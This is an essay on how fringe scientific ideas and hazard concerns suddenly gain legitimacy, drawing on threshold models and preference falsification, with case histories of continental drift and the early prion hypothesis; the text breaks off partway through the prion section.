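# What comes before a fringe technical concern gains sudden acceptance in science

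## What a legitimacy shift is and why it can be sudden

Some scientific ideas are disreputable for years, and researchers who raise them risk looking like cranks. Then, within months, these ideas become ordinary subjects for papers, grants and conferences. Continental drift went through such a change in the 1960s, and worries about the risks of artificial intelligence have gone through one since 2022.

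One example of a sudden shift is the lab-leak hypothesis, the idea that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. At first the most prominent American publications dismissed it, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact called it a debunked conspiracy theory. Then New York magazine ran a long article setting out some of the evidence. As the political scientist Yascha Mounk tells it in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a 2024 podcast conversation, three or four other mainstream outlets rushed to publish similar pieces, and within a few weeks people went from seeing the idea as the mark of a crank to thinking they should take it seriously. Mounk could find no obvious incident that set off the change. The evidence had not settled the matter, and Mounk still regards the origin of the virus as an open question.

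A legitimacy shift is a rapid change in whether a field treats a claim or worry as worth serious discussion, money or action. Acceptance can reach three levels. At the lowest, people can raise the idea without losing standing. At the middle level, the idea gets funding, journals and meetings. At the highest, most of the field believes it or acts on it. People who disagree about whether a field has "accepted" something are often talking about different levels. For example, one may cite a funded workshop while the other cites a poll in which most respondents were unconvinced. According to Mounk, the lab-leak hypothesis reached the lowest level among journalists very quickly. Reaching that level is weak evidence of how many of them believed it.

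Scientists in a field can privately find an idea plausible and say nothing, or repeat it in public without much conviction, and they can be wrong in either case.

### Factual claims and hazard concerns

A factual claim describes how the world is, such as that continents move. Evidence can settle it, perhaps slowly, and a historian can then ask both whether the field accepted the claim and whether it was true.

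A hazard concern is a worry that some work or technology could cause harm that has not yet happened. Researchers may never learn whether the worry was correct. If a field restricts the work and no disaster follows, the restrictions may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. If the field ignores the worry and no disaster follows, that is better evidence that the worry was wrong, but still weak evidence if the feared event is rare. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, there is about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Researchers can test parts of a hazard concern, such as whether an organism survives outside the laboratory, but often only the disaster itself would settle whether the concern as a whole was correct.

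So whether scientists accept or neglect a hazard concern doesn't show whether it is right. Hazard concerns probably also gain acceptance differently from factual claims. A scientist who resists a factual claim has to explain away more and more data. With a hazard concern there may be no decisive data, so scientists have more room to look to what their colleagues are doing.

### The threshold model

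The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), showed how a group can change its behavior abruptly without its members changing their minds. He considers yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a riot, whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others have joined. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person will. A low threshold need not mean strong conviction, because it also reflects what the person stands to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with it. A threshold model of a scientific field works the same way, but the choice is whether to say in public that a worry deserves attention.

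Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one rioter.

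Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share acting at time t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) acts in the next round, so r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the share stops changing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so the share keeps growing, but in the altered crowd F(1%) is 1%, so it stays at 1%.

The average threshold is 49.50 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other. If the crowds were two scientific fields, a survey of private attitudes would show almost no difference between them, yet one field would appear to have converted en masse and the other to contain a lone eccentric. Granovetter imagined newspapers making the same mistake about the crowds, blaming a crowd of radicals in one case and a deranged troublemaker in the other.

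The result also holds without the artificially even spacing of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its spread. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, and just past that point it jumps to nearly 100. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half of them end with no rioters or one. Friendships matter too. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting will stay out, but if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, and friends count double, the perceived share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

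Forty years later, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let simulated people act slightly at random, with an average error rate of 3%. At Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of their 100-person groups reached nearly full participation with exact thresholds. With the added noise, all of them did within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. In groups with too few instigators, random errors sometimes produced one, and a movement that would otherwise have failed spread.

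This qualification is more encouraging for forecasts about a large field than a small one, and only a few dozen specialists may be able to judge an obscure concern. A round in a simulation also has no fixed length in months, so the date remains uncertain even when the outcome is close to certain.

Threshold models add little when people are not responding to one another. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. A decisive measurement can affect a scientific field in the same way, changing many minds at once but independently, so a sudden shift over a factual claim may not involve a cascade. Such measurements are seldom available for concerns about hazards.

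### Opinions people keep to themselves

Granovetter noticed that thresholds can be passed without anyone knowing it if people who have already made a choice hide it. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory on such concealment. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's private beliefs in public because of social pressure. Kuran's main subject is politics, but the examples in the conversation with Mounk include intellectuals who misstate their view of a theory because they fear ridicule or ostracism.

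*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models each person as having a private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which they show to others. They choose what to show by weighing the rewards and punishments for supporting each side against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. Those rewards and punishments depend on how many people already support each side. People who strongly dislike a government stop pretending to support it sooner than people who mildly dislike it, but all of them may be waiting for more people to oppose it openly.

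In Kuran's model, growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. In one of his worked cases, a fifth of the population privately sides wholly with the opposition, yet public opposition stays at zero. If the discontent is there, a jump in people's estimate of how many others would join can start a revolution. A fall in the relative penalty for dissent can both prepare a revolution and start one. If the model applies to science, new results could shift researchers' private opinions for years with no outward sign, until an open letter changes their view of what their colleagues think, or a new funder makes the subject safer to work on.

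Kuran also proposes a measure of a calm society's hidden potential for change. It is the distance from present public opposition to the level it would reach after a successful revolution, minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start the revolution, divided by the largest change possible. In one example, opposition could go from 0 to 0.8, but only if expectations first jump by 0.5, so the potential is 0.3. In another, it could go from 0 to 1 after a jump of 0.2, so the potential is 0.8. Public opposition is zero in both, so an observer who sees only public statements cannot tell which society is close to revolution.

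Kuran's most telling case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Khomeini's permission to stay in France was due to end in April 1979, and in December 1978 his aides were still looking for somewhere else for him to live in exile.

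Afterwards the revolution looked inevitable. Once it was safe to speak, people's hidden grievances came out together, and a writer could use them to support almost any explanation. Participants had reason to exaggerate how early they had turned against the Shah. Kuran adds that historians look for causes as big as the event and overlook small accidents, a form of hindsight bias.

This is also a problem for Kuran, because some of the evidence that Iranians had been hiding their opinions comes from what they said after the revolution. Kuran concedes in a note that people who had served the Shah had a strong incentive to say they did it only to avoid reprisals. A scientist who says after a legitimacy shift that there had always been something in the idea is no more reliable. Without a measurement of opinion from before the shift, researchers can't tell whether such people had concealed their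 belief or changed their minds late.

The sociologist Randall Collins doesn't think surprise is unavoidable. Writing for the History News Network, he distinguishes tipping-point revolutions, like those of the Arab Spring, from revolutions with long-term roots in the breakdown of a state, and says the theory of state breakdown allowed him to predict the anti-Soviet revolutions of 1989–91. Kuran answers, in the conversation with Mounk, that many countries shared Iran's inequality and religious repression but had no revolution. This seems to be a good argument that the timing of revolutions can't be predicted, but a weaker one against estimating their risk. Knowing which places are under strain helps a forecaster even if most of them have no revolution.

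Charles Kurzman's *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* argues from the Iranian case that people in a revolution act largely on guesses about what others will do, and that these guesses can shift quickly in ways that neither participants nor observers can predict. Granovetter's model needs thresholds to stay stable while the process runs. If Kurzman is right, they may not, and even a perfect survey taken a month earlier could have failed to show what was coming. *Addicted to Conforming* (Zulfiqar, 2026) argues that each act of misrepresentation makes the next one psychologically easier, so conformity becomes a habit. A field that has avoided a subject for decades might therefore stay silent long after the original penalties have gone.

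### What a forecaster would need to observe

Predicting a legitimacy shift would require measuring private opinion anonymously and separately from public statements. Forecasters would need the distribution of thresholds rather than just the average, especially at the low end, where one missing person stopped Granovetter's second crowd. They would also need to know what members of the field believe about one another, who pays attention to whom, and the risks of speaking out. Silence would have to be measured separately from false statements, since scientists probably keep quiet more often than they lie. *A Shy Voter Model* (2026) treats people who hide their opinions as a separate group with no influence on their neighbours, and the size of that group helps determine whether opinion in the model changes smoothly or in a jump.

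Granovetter describes one test of how good such measurements must be. David Dozier had data on the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He used 18 of the villages to estimate thresholds from the women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the estimates explained less than half the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary regression. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions approached 100% accuracy. But Granovetter points out that nobody could have measured some of those characteristics in advance. A scientific field also rarely has 18 comparable earlier cases to learn from.

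Forecasters therefore fall back on signals. A signal is something observable before a legitimacy shift that might have helped predict it, and its lead time is the time between the two. Kuran suggests private talk as one signal, since a journalist who goes to many dinner parties may notice opinion changing before anyone prints it. Another possible signal is a statement against interest, which is a public warning by an insider whose own work, income or standing it could harm. Such a person should have a high threshold for speaking out, so the warning suggests either strong private belief or a sense that others are about to follow. It may also have more influence than most warnings, since Kuran gives more weight to influential people, counting a lieutenant in the capital for more than a peasant in a remote region. Researchers have also run experiments on committed minorities, small groups that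 hold their position whatever everyone else does.

A vivid signal can be a poor predictor. The Arab Spring began after a Tunisian street vendor set himself on fire, but Kuran notes that tens of other people had done the same without starting an uprising. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across a whole class of cases, was low. How far a signal should move a forecast from the base rate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears in cases that succeeded than in cases that failed. The forecaster also needs a resolvable question, one worded so that anyone can later tell what the answer was. For example, "the field will take the worry seriously" could be made resolvable by changing it to "more than half the respondents to a named survey will call it a priority by a given date".

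In 1989 Kuran hoped that better polling might soon make it possible to track hidden discontent, but in 1995 published *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. The 1989 paper already contained one reason for doubt, that forecasts can change what they predict. Announcing that a revolution is likely may set it off or prompt the government to prevent it. An anonymous poll showing that most of a field privately shares some worry would have the same problem, because everyone in the field could read it.

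## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Continental drift is the idea that the continents move over geological time. It is now part of plate tectonics, a theory from the late 1960s in which the Earth's outer shell is made of large rigid plates that carry the continents a few centimeters a year. Most geologists rejected drift for about forty years, then accepted it within a few years. Drift is a factual claim rather than a warning about a hazard.

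The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and argued for it in a book in 1915. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of historians' and philosophers' accounts of the episode, lists the main evidence. Africa and South America fit together, and similar sequences of rock appear on both. Their fossils are very similar up to the Cretaceous period but much less so afterwards. Glaciers left debris in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia at a time when the northern hemisphere was tropical, which is hard to explain if the continents were then where they are now. Some of Wegener's other evidence was bad. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) mentions measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe at ten meters a year, which is far too fast.

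Translations of Wegener's book in 1924 set off an international debate, which he mostly lost. Many geologists preferred to explain the fossils shared by different continents by land bridges that had since sunk without trace. In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium that hardened American opinion against drift. One contributor, R. T. Chamberlin, complained that believing Wegener would mean forgetting 70 years of geology and starting again. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, ridicule kept Wegener from a professorship at any German university, and he took one at Graz, in Austria, in 1924.

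Supporters could still publish. Steven Dutch notes in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* that the Geological Society of America gave Frank Taylor, an early advocate, 43 pages of its bulletin in 1910. Reginald Daly defended drift while a professor at Harvard. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a long synthesis of the evidence in 1937, but it had little effect in North America. Drift had more supporters in Europe, and a larger share of geologists accepted it in Europe's colonies and former colonies.

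### Why American geologists were more hostile

In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists were hostile to drift because of commitments they had made before Wegener proposed it. They prized the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which a scientist weighs several explanations against the observations before choosing one, and Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for support. They also connected good scientific method with democracy, so a single grand theory struck them as autocratic.

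American geologists were also committed to a particular account of isostasy, the principle that the crust floats on denser material below. American surveyors had predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely by assuming that mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. Drift contradicted that assumption, because the forces involved in moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than others. The Americans kept the assumption and rejected drift. They were also attached to using the present as a guide to the past. A geologist who finds tropical fossils normally infers a tropical climate, but this becomes harder if continents can carry their rocks from one climate to another.

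The historian Henry Frankel has a simpler explanation, which Works in Progress finds appealing but underspecified. Geologists had no standard way of taking notes, so they mainly trusted local work and people they knew. They could easily dismiss drift if their local rocks posed no puzzle that it would solve. Dutch agrees that for Americans drift answered questions nobody was asking, since few of them worked in the southern hemisphere. The sociologist John Stewart's data cover geologists who expressed a view of drift up to the 1950s. Those familiar with southern-hemisphere material tended to support it, as did those trained outside the earth sciences. Scientists who had published more tended to view it more negatively.

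Stewart's correlations fit Frankel's explanation well, but they also fit Oreskes's, because geologists trained outside the United States would have absorbed fewer of the American commitments. Stewart attributes the publication effect to investment in orthodoxy, but concedes that the data allow other interpretations. Familiarity with southern rocks could also have influenced geologists' views through evidence alone, since those rocks held the best evidence.

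### The missing mechanism

The usual explanation for the rejection of continental drift is that Wegener could not show what moved the continents. The physicist James Trefil, for example, writes that plate tectonics supplied a mechanism that drift conspicuously lacked. Wegener did propose forces, from the tides and the Earth's rotation, but they were much too weak to push continents through the ocean floor.

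Oreskes calls the usual explanation, that drift was rejected because it lacked a mechanism, false, because other scientists proposed better mechanisms within a few years. Daly suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that heat from radioactivity periodically melts the layer beneath the continents, allowing small forces to move them. Arthur Holmes, in Britain, argued that the same heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock under the crust. These currents would rise where continents split, sink at the ocean deeps, and drag continents along in between. Geophysicists objected that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as they would through a solid. Holmes answered that rock can be rigid during a sudden shock but flow under slow pressure. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of drift,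 but opposition remained just as strong.

*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* summarizes the philosopher Rachel Laudan's argument that drift's lack of a known mechanism was a worse problem than the usual account suggests, but also a less important one. Any conceivable mechanism seemed to conflict with the physics of a solid Earth. Isostasy conflicted with it too, but geologists accepted isostasy because the evidence was overwhelming. Laudan concludes that strong enough evidence could have won acceptance for drift without a known cause. This is roughly what happened in the 1960s. When geologists accepted plate tectonics, they could describe how the plates moved but did not know what force moved them.

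Scientists at the time cared about mechanisms. In *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (1966), the geophysicist Fred Vine called the lack of a plausible mechanism one of the "main stumbling blocks" throughout the controversy. He thought a new idea about the sea floor had made drift seem feasible again to many people. Under that idea, continents no longer had to plough through the ocean floor, because the floor moved with them. So it seems geologists needed to be shown that drift was physically possible, but didn't need to know exactly what drove it.

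The evidence also improved. Oreskes denies that a lack of evidence was the problem with drift, and points out that later work largely confirmed what Wegener and du Toit presented. But in a 1988 paper, Oreskes distinguished the evidence of the 1920s, similarities that an observer had to judge by eye, from the geophysical measurements of the 1960s. A reasonable geologist in 1926 could have doubted the earlier evidence.

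### Magnetism in old rocks

As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetized in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, so old rocks record where the magnetic pole lay relative to them. New instruments made this record measurable in the 1950s. Patrick Blackett's group in London inferred from it that England had turned 30 degrees clockwise and moved north, and that India had moved 7,000 km north in 80 million years.

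Keith Runcorn's group, first at Cambridge and then at Newcastle, tried to explain such results without drift by supposing that the pole had wandered while the continents stayed still. To test this, they measured North American rocks. If only the pole had moved, rocks from North America and Europe should have recorded the same polar path. The group found two paths, separated by a consistent gap. The gap disappeared if the two continents had once been joined, and Runcorn came to support drift.

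Few others followed. Most geologists didn't know enough about this work, called paleomagnetism, to judge it, and its specialists disagreed among themselves. Dan McKenzie, who later helped develop plate tectonics, thinks the majority were right to wait. The method gives a rock's past latitude but not its longitude, and it relies on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. McKenzie adds that long chains of reasoning in the earth sciences are rarely correct. Still, Oreskes credits the paleomagnetic results with inspiring Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton.

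In 1960 Hess proposed that hot rock rises under the mid-ocean ridges, forms new sea floor, spreads outwards on both sides and sinks at the ocean trenches. Robert Dietz proposed a similar account in 1961 and named it sea-floor spreading. Hess called his paper, published in 1962, "an essay in geopoetry", but it made sense of recent findings. Surveyors had shown that the ridges form a single system about 60,000 km long, and nobody had found ocean sediment older than the middle of the Cretaceous. Much of the data came from military research. The US Navy, which wanted maps of the sea floor for its submarines, supplied nearly 90% of academic oceanographic funding in the 1950s.

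### The stripes

Some of these surveys had found long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the floor of the northeast Pacific. Geophysicists were finding that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that north becomes south. If new sea floor forms at a ridge and records the field as it cools, each reversal should leave a boundary in the rock, and spreading should carry a copy of it away on each side. The stripes should therefore run parallel to the ridge and form mirror images across it.

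Lawrence Morley, a geophysicist at the Geological Survey of Canada, was the first, or one of the first, to realize this. In early 1963 he submitted the idea to *Nature* and then to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*. Both rejected it as too speculative, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. Morley had maps of the stripes but not the raw data, which was still classified, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity.

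In September of that year, *Nature* published the same hypothesis from Cambridge. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, began with a ship's survey of a small part of the Carlsberg Ridge in the Indian Ocean. They used a computer to calculate the magnetization of two undersea volcanoes, one of which appeared to be reversed. They then calculated the magnetic pattern that alternating blocks about 20 km wide would produce, and found that it had the general form of the observed profiles. They didn't try to match those profiles in detail. Vine later admitted that there had been very little concrete evidence for the idea and that in some ways it posed more problems than it solved. Many researchers thought the Pacific stripes weren't parallel to any ridge, and nobody could match any stripes except the central one from one ridge crossing to the next.

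Morley's rejection is weak evidence that journals refused to consider drift at all. The Cambridge paper was also speculative, but it had a survey and some calculations behind it. Editors may have set a higher bar for a disreputable idea than for a respectable one, which wouldn't show up in a list of published papers. Morley recalls in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986) that he left the field in 1965.

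### From a pattern to a rate

To calculate from the stripes how fast the seafloor was spreading, geologists needed to know when Earth's magnetic field had reversed. Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple dated lavas on land by the decay of potassium into argon and noted which way each was magnetized. By 1966 they had a timescale of reversals covering the last 4 million years. Neil Opdyke and colleagues independently found the same sequence in cores of deep-sea sediment.

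The most convincing magnetic stripes came from the South Pacific. Walter Pitman, of the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, analyzed several magnetic profiles across the ridge there, and one, Eltanin-19, was almost perfectly symmetrical. Senior researchers at Lamont had argued that the magnetic data didn't fit the hypothesis. Pitman's colleague James Heirtzler at first said the profile was too perfect and must come from electrical currents in the mantle. The result was presented to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966 and, according to the historian William Glen, overwhelmed the audience.

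A spreading rate is the distance of a reversal from the ridge divided by the reversal's age. The field last reversed about 700,000 years ago on the timescale Vine used. Suppose the edge of the central stripe lies 31 km from the middle of the ridge, which is about right for Eltanin-19. Then the rate is

31 km ÷ 700,000 years = 3,100,000 cm ÷ 700,000 years ≈ 4.4 cm per year.

The other side moves away at the same speed, so the two sides separate at nearly 9 cm a year.

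A single rate can't test the theory, because any distance divided by any age gives one. Other reversals have to give the same rate. At 4.4 cm a year, a boundary 2.5 million years old should be 110 km from the ridge. When Vine plotted distance against age for several reversals, the points fell close to a straight line. Their small deviations from the line matched those at the Juan de Fuca Ridge, 11,000 km away near Vancouver Island, which suggested small errors in the timescale rather than in the theory. Vine also checked the rate near Iceland without using magnetism. The sea floor there extends about 600 km from the ridge to the edge of the continental rock, and volcanic rocks from the time of the split are about 60 million years old, which gives 1 cm a year. The magnetic stripes there implied slightly less.

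The calculated spreading rate depended heavily on the dates of the magnetic reversals. In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson had tried the same calculation at the Juan de Fuca Ridge with an older timescale. It put the last reversal at a million years ago and omitted the brief Jaramillo event, which had not yet been discovered. Spreading seemed slow, at 1.5 cm a year, and very erratic. With the corrected timescale, the rate was 2.9 cm a year and much steadier. Vine remarked that with more faith in the idea, he and Wilson could have predicted the Jaramillo event from the sea floor.

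### The earthquake test

Earthquakes provided a second test. The mid-ocean ridges are broken into segments, offset from one another along faults. Wilson pointed out in 1965 that if new floor is spreading from two neighboring segments, the rock between them must slip in the opposite direction to the one expected under the obvious interpretation, that the faults had pulled apart a once continuous ridge. He called these transform faults.

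Earthquake waves reveal which way a fault slipped, and the United States had recently helped set up a worldwide network of standardized seismographs to monitor nuclear tests. Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, used earthquake records to check the direction of slip, and in November 1966 he presented the result, which matched Wilson's prediction. Cox thought this suddenly made it very hard not to take transform faults seriously.

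In 1967 and 1968 McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, described the motions as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere. Further work followed quickly, as abstracts collected in TalkOrigins' *continental drift* show. In 1968 Heirtzler, the former doubter, was first author of a paper reporting symmetrical stripes in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian oceans that agreed well with drift. Isacks, Oliver and Sykes compared about a hundred earthquakes with the predicted motions of six large blocks, and saw no serious obstacle to the theory anywhere in seismology.

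### Who changed their minds, and when

The geologist Ursula Marvin dated American scientists' shift toward continental drift to the winter of 1966. Until then, most had remained confident that the continents were fixed. In April 1967, *Science News* still described geologists as split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof (reprinted in Saey, 2017, *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*).

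In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), the sociologist Peter Messeri used publications from the 1960s and early 1970s to determine when each of 96 North American earth scientists adopted moving continents as a basis for research. Those who did so by 1963 had careers 19 years longer, on average, than those who had not. In 1964 the gap was 23 years. It began to narrow in 1966 and then reversed, with younger scientists adopting the idea sooner. This pattern fits poorly with Planck's principle, the claim that new theories win when their older opponents die.

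Messeri's explanation is that adopting a disreputable theory carries a professional risk that established scientists, like Granovetter's tenured teachers, can more easily take. However, the averages for those years are based on only a small number of early adopters. Stewart's finding that much-published scientists were more hostile to drift before 1960 may be compatible with this explanation. Most senior scientists may have based too much of their work on fixed continents to consider drift, while the few who were persuaded could safely say so.

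Some geologists accepted plate tectonics late or never. *Acceptance of Plate Tectonic Theory by Geologists* (Nitecki and colleagues, 1978) surveyed the profession about a decade after the shift and found a large majority in favor but some still unconvinced. The survey is good evidence of how widely the theory was accepted by then, but weaker evidence of when each person changed their mind, since that relies on memory. Acceptance also varied by specialty. In the European Geosciences Union article *Plate Tectonics and Ocean Drilling*, Helmut Weissert, a student in Zürich in the late 1960s, recalls that there was no course on plate tectonics there. The professor of Alpine geology thought the theory interesting but unworkable for the Alps. Dutch describes American skeptics conceding the theory in stages, accepting plate motion for the last 200 million years but not for earlier periods.

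The evidence probably started the shift, and imitation probably accelerated it. The evidence was strong enough to persuade many scientists independently, but Marvin wrote of a bandwagon effect. The French geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, a participant, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that scientists adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it, and set contrary observations aside. The historian Homer LeGrand adds that a rival theory, in which the Earth is expanding, could also account for Eltanin-19. It lost partly because its supporters were few, lacked standing and were inactive in the crucial years. The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks consensus would have taken much longer without such social influences. Little evidence suggests that a majority had privately believed in drift beforehand, though nobody ran an anonymous poll that could rule it out.

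### What an observer could have seen

An observer at the end of 1963 could have found a few respected converts, including Runcorn and Hess, and heard Wilson declare that earth science was "ripe for a major scientific revolution". The best signal was the stripe hypothesis, because it made a specific prediction and ships and aircraft were already collecting the data to test it. The Navy surveyed the ridge southwest of Iceland from the air that year, and its data turned out to show symmetrical stripes. But most of the profession still considered drift absurd, and the observer might have learned from Morley that two journals had rejected his paper. It would have been reasonable to expect a decisive test within several years, but not to be confident of the result.

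By early 1966 the case for continental drift was much stronger. Wilson had described symmetrical stripes at the Juan de Fuca Ridge, the reversal timescale had been corrected, and the sediment cores matched it. Someone at Lamont who had seen the Eltanin-19 magnetic profile could have forecast a shift in opinion less than a year ahead. A poll of American geologists at the time would probably have suggested that no shift was coming, since most had not seen the evidence.

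The lowest level of acceptance, freedom to raise the idea, is the hardest to date. Scientists in parts of Europe and the southern hemisphere nearly always had that freedom, while American geophysicists seem to have gained it between about 1963 and 1966. The middle level came in 1966 and 1967, with the two meetings and a series of papers in leading journals, and in 1968 the Deep Sea Drilling Project set out to test sea-floor spreading directly. Most researchers close to the evidence believed in drift by the end of 1967, and most earth scientists did by the early 1970s. Oreskes described this history as a "slow convergence of ideas and evidence", in a commentary quoted by Physics Today's *Plate tectonics “holds lessons for today’s debates about human-induced climate change”* (2013). The evidence took about 15 years to converge, counting from the first paleomagnetic results, but American opinion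 changed mostly in the last one or two years.

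## Prions, 1967 to 2010

Prions are infectious proteins that cause fatal brain diseases by making normal copies of the same protein take on their abnormal shape. In the 1960s biologists thought every infectious agent had to contain DNA or RNA, and the idea of an infectious protein was still considered heresy when the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner revived it in 1982. He won a Nobel Prize for it in 1997. Like continental drift, it is a factual claim, but no single measurement settled it, and much of the field accepted it before some of the strongest evidence arrived.

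Scrapie is a prion disease that kills sheep and goats. Kuru spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who ate the brains of dead relatives in funeral rites. Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD) is a rapid dementia that affects about one person in a million each year. All three leave the brain full of microscopic holes, which led researchers to suspect that the human diseases were infectious, like scrapie. They injected patients' brain tissue into chimpanzees, which fell ill, and reported the result for kuru in 1966 and for CJD in 1968.

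Researchers blamed "slow viruses" because symptoms took so long to appear. But Prusiner (1998) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Prions*, that the patient who drew him to the subject in 1972 had no fever and no immune response, which is odd for a viral infection.

### Why an infectious protein seemed impossible

In 1967 it was reasonable to doubt that a protein could be infectious. Viruses and bacteria multiply by copying their nucleic acid, which is DNA or RNA. Cells build proteins from instructions in nucleic acid and have no known way to use one protein as instructions for another. Francis Crick called this one-way flow of information the central dogma of molecular biology. Prusiner later compared skeptics about prions to the scientists who had refused to believe that genes consist of DNA, but he conceded that the earlier skeptics had little evidence on their side, whereas the skeptics about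 prions had more than 30 years of it.

The radiobiologist Tikvah Alper produced some of the first strong evidence that the infectious agent was not a virus. Radiation inactivates a virus by damaging its nucleic acid, and a smaller nucleic acid takes a larger dose because it is harder to hit. Alper and colleagues exposed infected tissue to ionizing radiation, and to ultraviolet light at wavelengths that would inactivate a viral nucleic acid. The tissue stayed infectious, so any nucleic acid in the agent seemed too small to belong to a virus. Another group found that the wavelengths that destroyed infectivity were closer to those that damage proteins, according to *Viroids, Satellite RNAs and Prions*. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) extended Alper's observations to related diseases. But according to *Kuru*, a memoir of the work there, they also warned that calculating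 size from radiation doses probably underestimated how large a hidden nucleic acid could be.

Also in 1967, the theoretical chemist J. S. Griffith proposed several ways in which a protein could multiply. In one, which is close to the present theory, the body already makes the protein in a harmless shape, and a few misfolded copies act as seeds that make normal copies misfold. Nothing has to copy the protein's sequence, so this mechanism does not contradict the central dogma. *Types and Strains* quotes Griffith's assurance that there was "no reason to fear" that a protein agent would bring down the theory of molecular biology. But Griffith's paper had little effect on the general belief that the agent was a virus, according to *An Orthodox Heresy* (Reeves, 2002), a study of how Prusiner argued for prions.

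Such ideas were also slow to test. To measure the infectivity of one sample, researchers had to inject about 60 mice and wait a year. Prusiner thinks the delays encouraged people to publish inconclusive results. Researchers then found a form of scrapie that made hamsters ill in about 70 days, and a test based on it needed four animals. The new test took about a fifth of the time and used a fifteenth of the animals, so a laboratory could do about 75 times as much work. Prusiner puts the gain at nearly 100-fold.

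### The 1982 paper and its reception

*Novel proteinaceous infectious particles cause scrapie* (Prusiner, 1982) gave six lines of evidence that the scrapie agent contains a protein it needs to infect. For example, enzymes that digest protein made the agent less infectious. Five procedures aimed at nucleic acids did not inactivate it.

The paper described two models. In one, a tight protein coat protects a small nucleic acid, and in the other there is only protein. Prusiner called the first model the most plausible and the second "clearly heretical", and wrote that skepticism about the second was justified. But he also proposed a new name, "prion", from "proteinaceous" and "infectious", which drew readers' attention to the protein. A colleague, Frank Masiarz, had refused to continue working on the article because he saw no point in naming something nobody yet knew existed.

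The name "prion" caused much of the anger that followed. Richard Kimberlin, a scrapie researcher, replied in *Nature* that the data fitted a simpler hypothesis, in which a small nucleic acid that codes for no protein binds to a protein made by the host. He preferred the name "virino". In 1985 Richard Carp and colleagues complained that "prion" covered both protein alone and protein with nucleic acid, which made it hard to argue precisely. In 1986 the journalist Gary Taubes wrote a hostile profile describing how a small field had become a big-money enterprise.

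Prusiner had taken a risk. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI), the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had declined to renew his funding, and his tenure was in doubt until the 1982 paper saved it. In *A conversation with Stanley Prusiner* (Neill, 2024), he says that an editor at *Science* delayed the paper for fear of embarrassing the journal, and that *Science* published it only once the *San Francisco Chronicle* had a front-page story ready. He was recalling this four decades later, after his view had prevailed. Reeves points out that Prusiner called the skepticism justified in 1982 but was describing it as dogma by 1995.

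### The evidence from genes, 1985 to 1994

Prusiner's group purified infectious material from hamster brains and found a protein that resisted digestion and was missing from healthy brains. They named it prion protein, or PrP. Researchers used part of its amino acid sequence to search for the matching gene. In 1985 Prusiner and Charles Weissmann, of Zurich, reported that the gene was in the chromosomes of healthy animals but not in the infectious particles.

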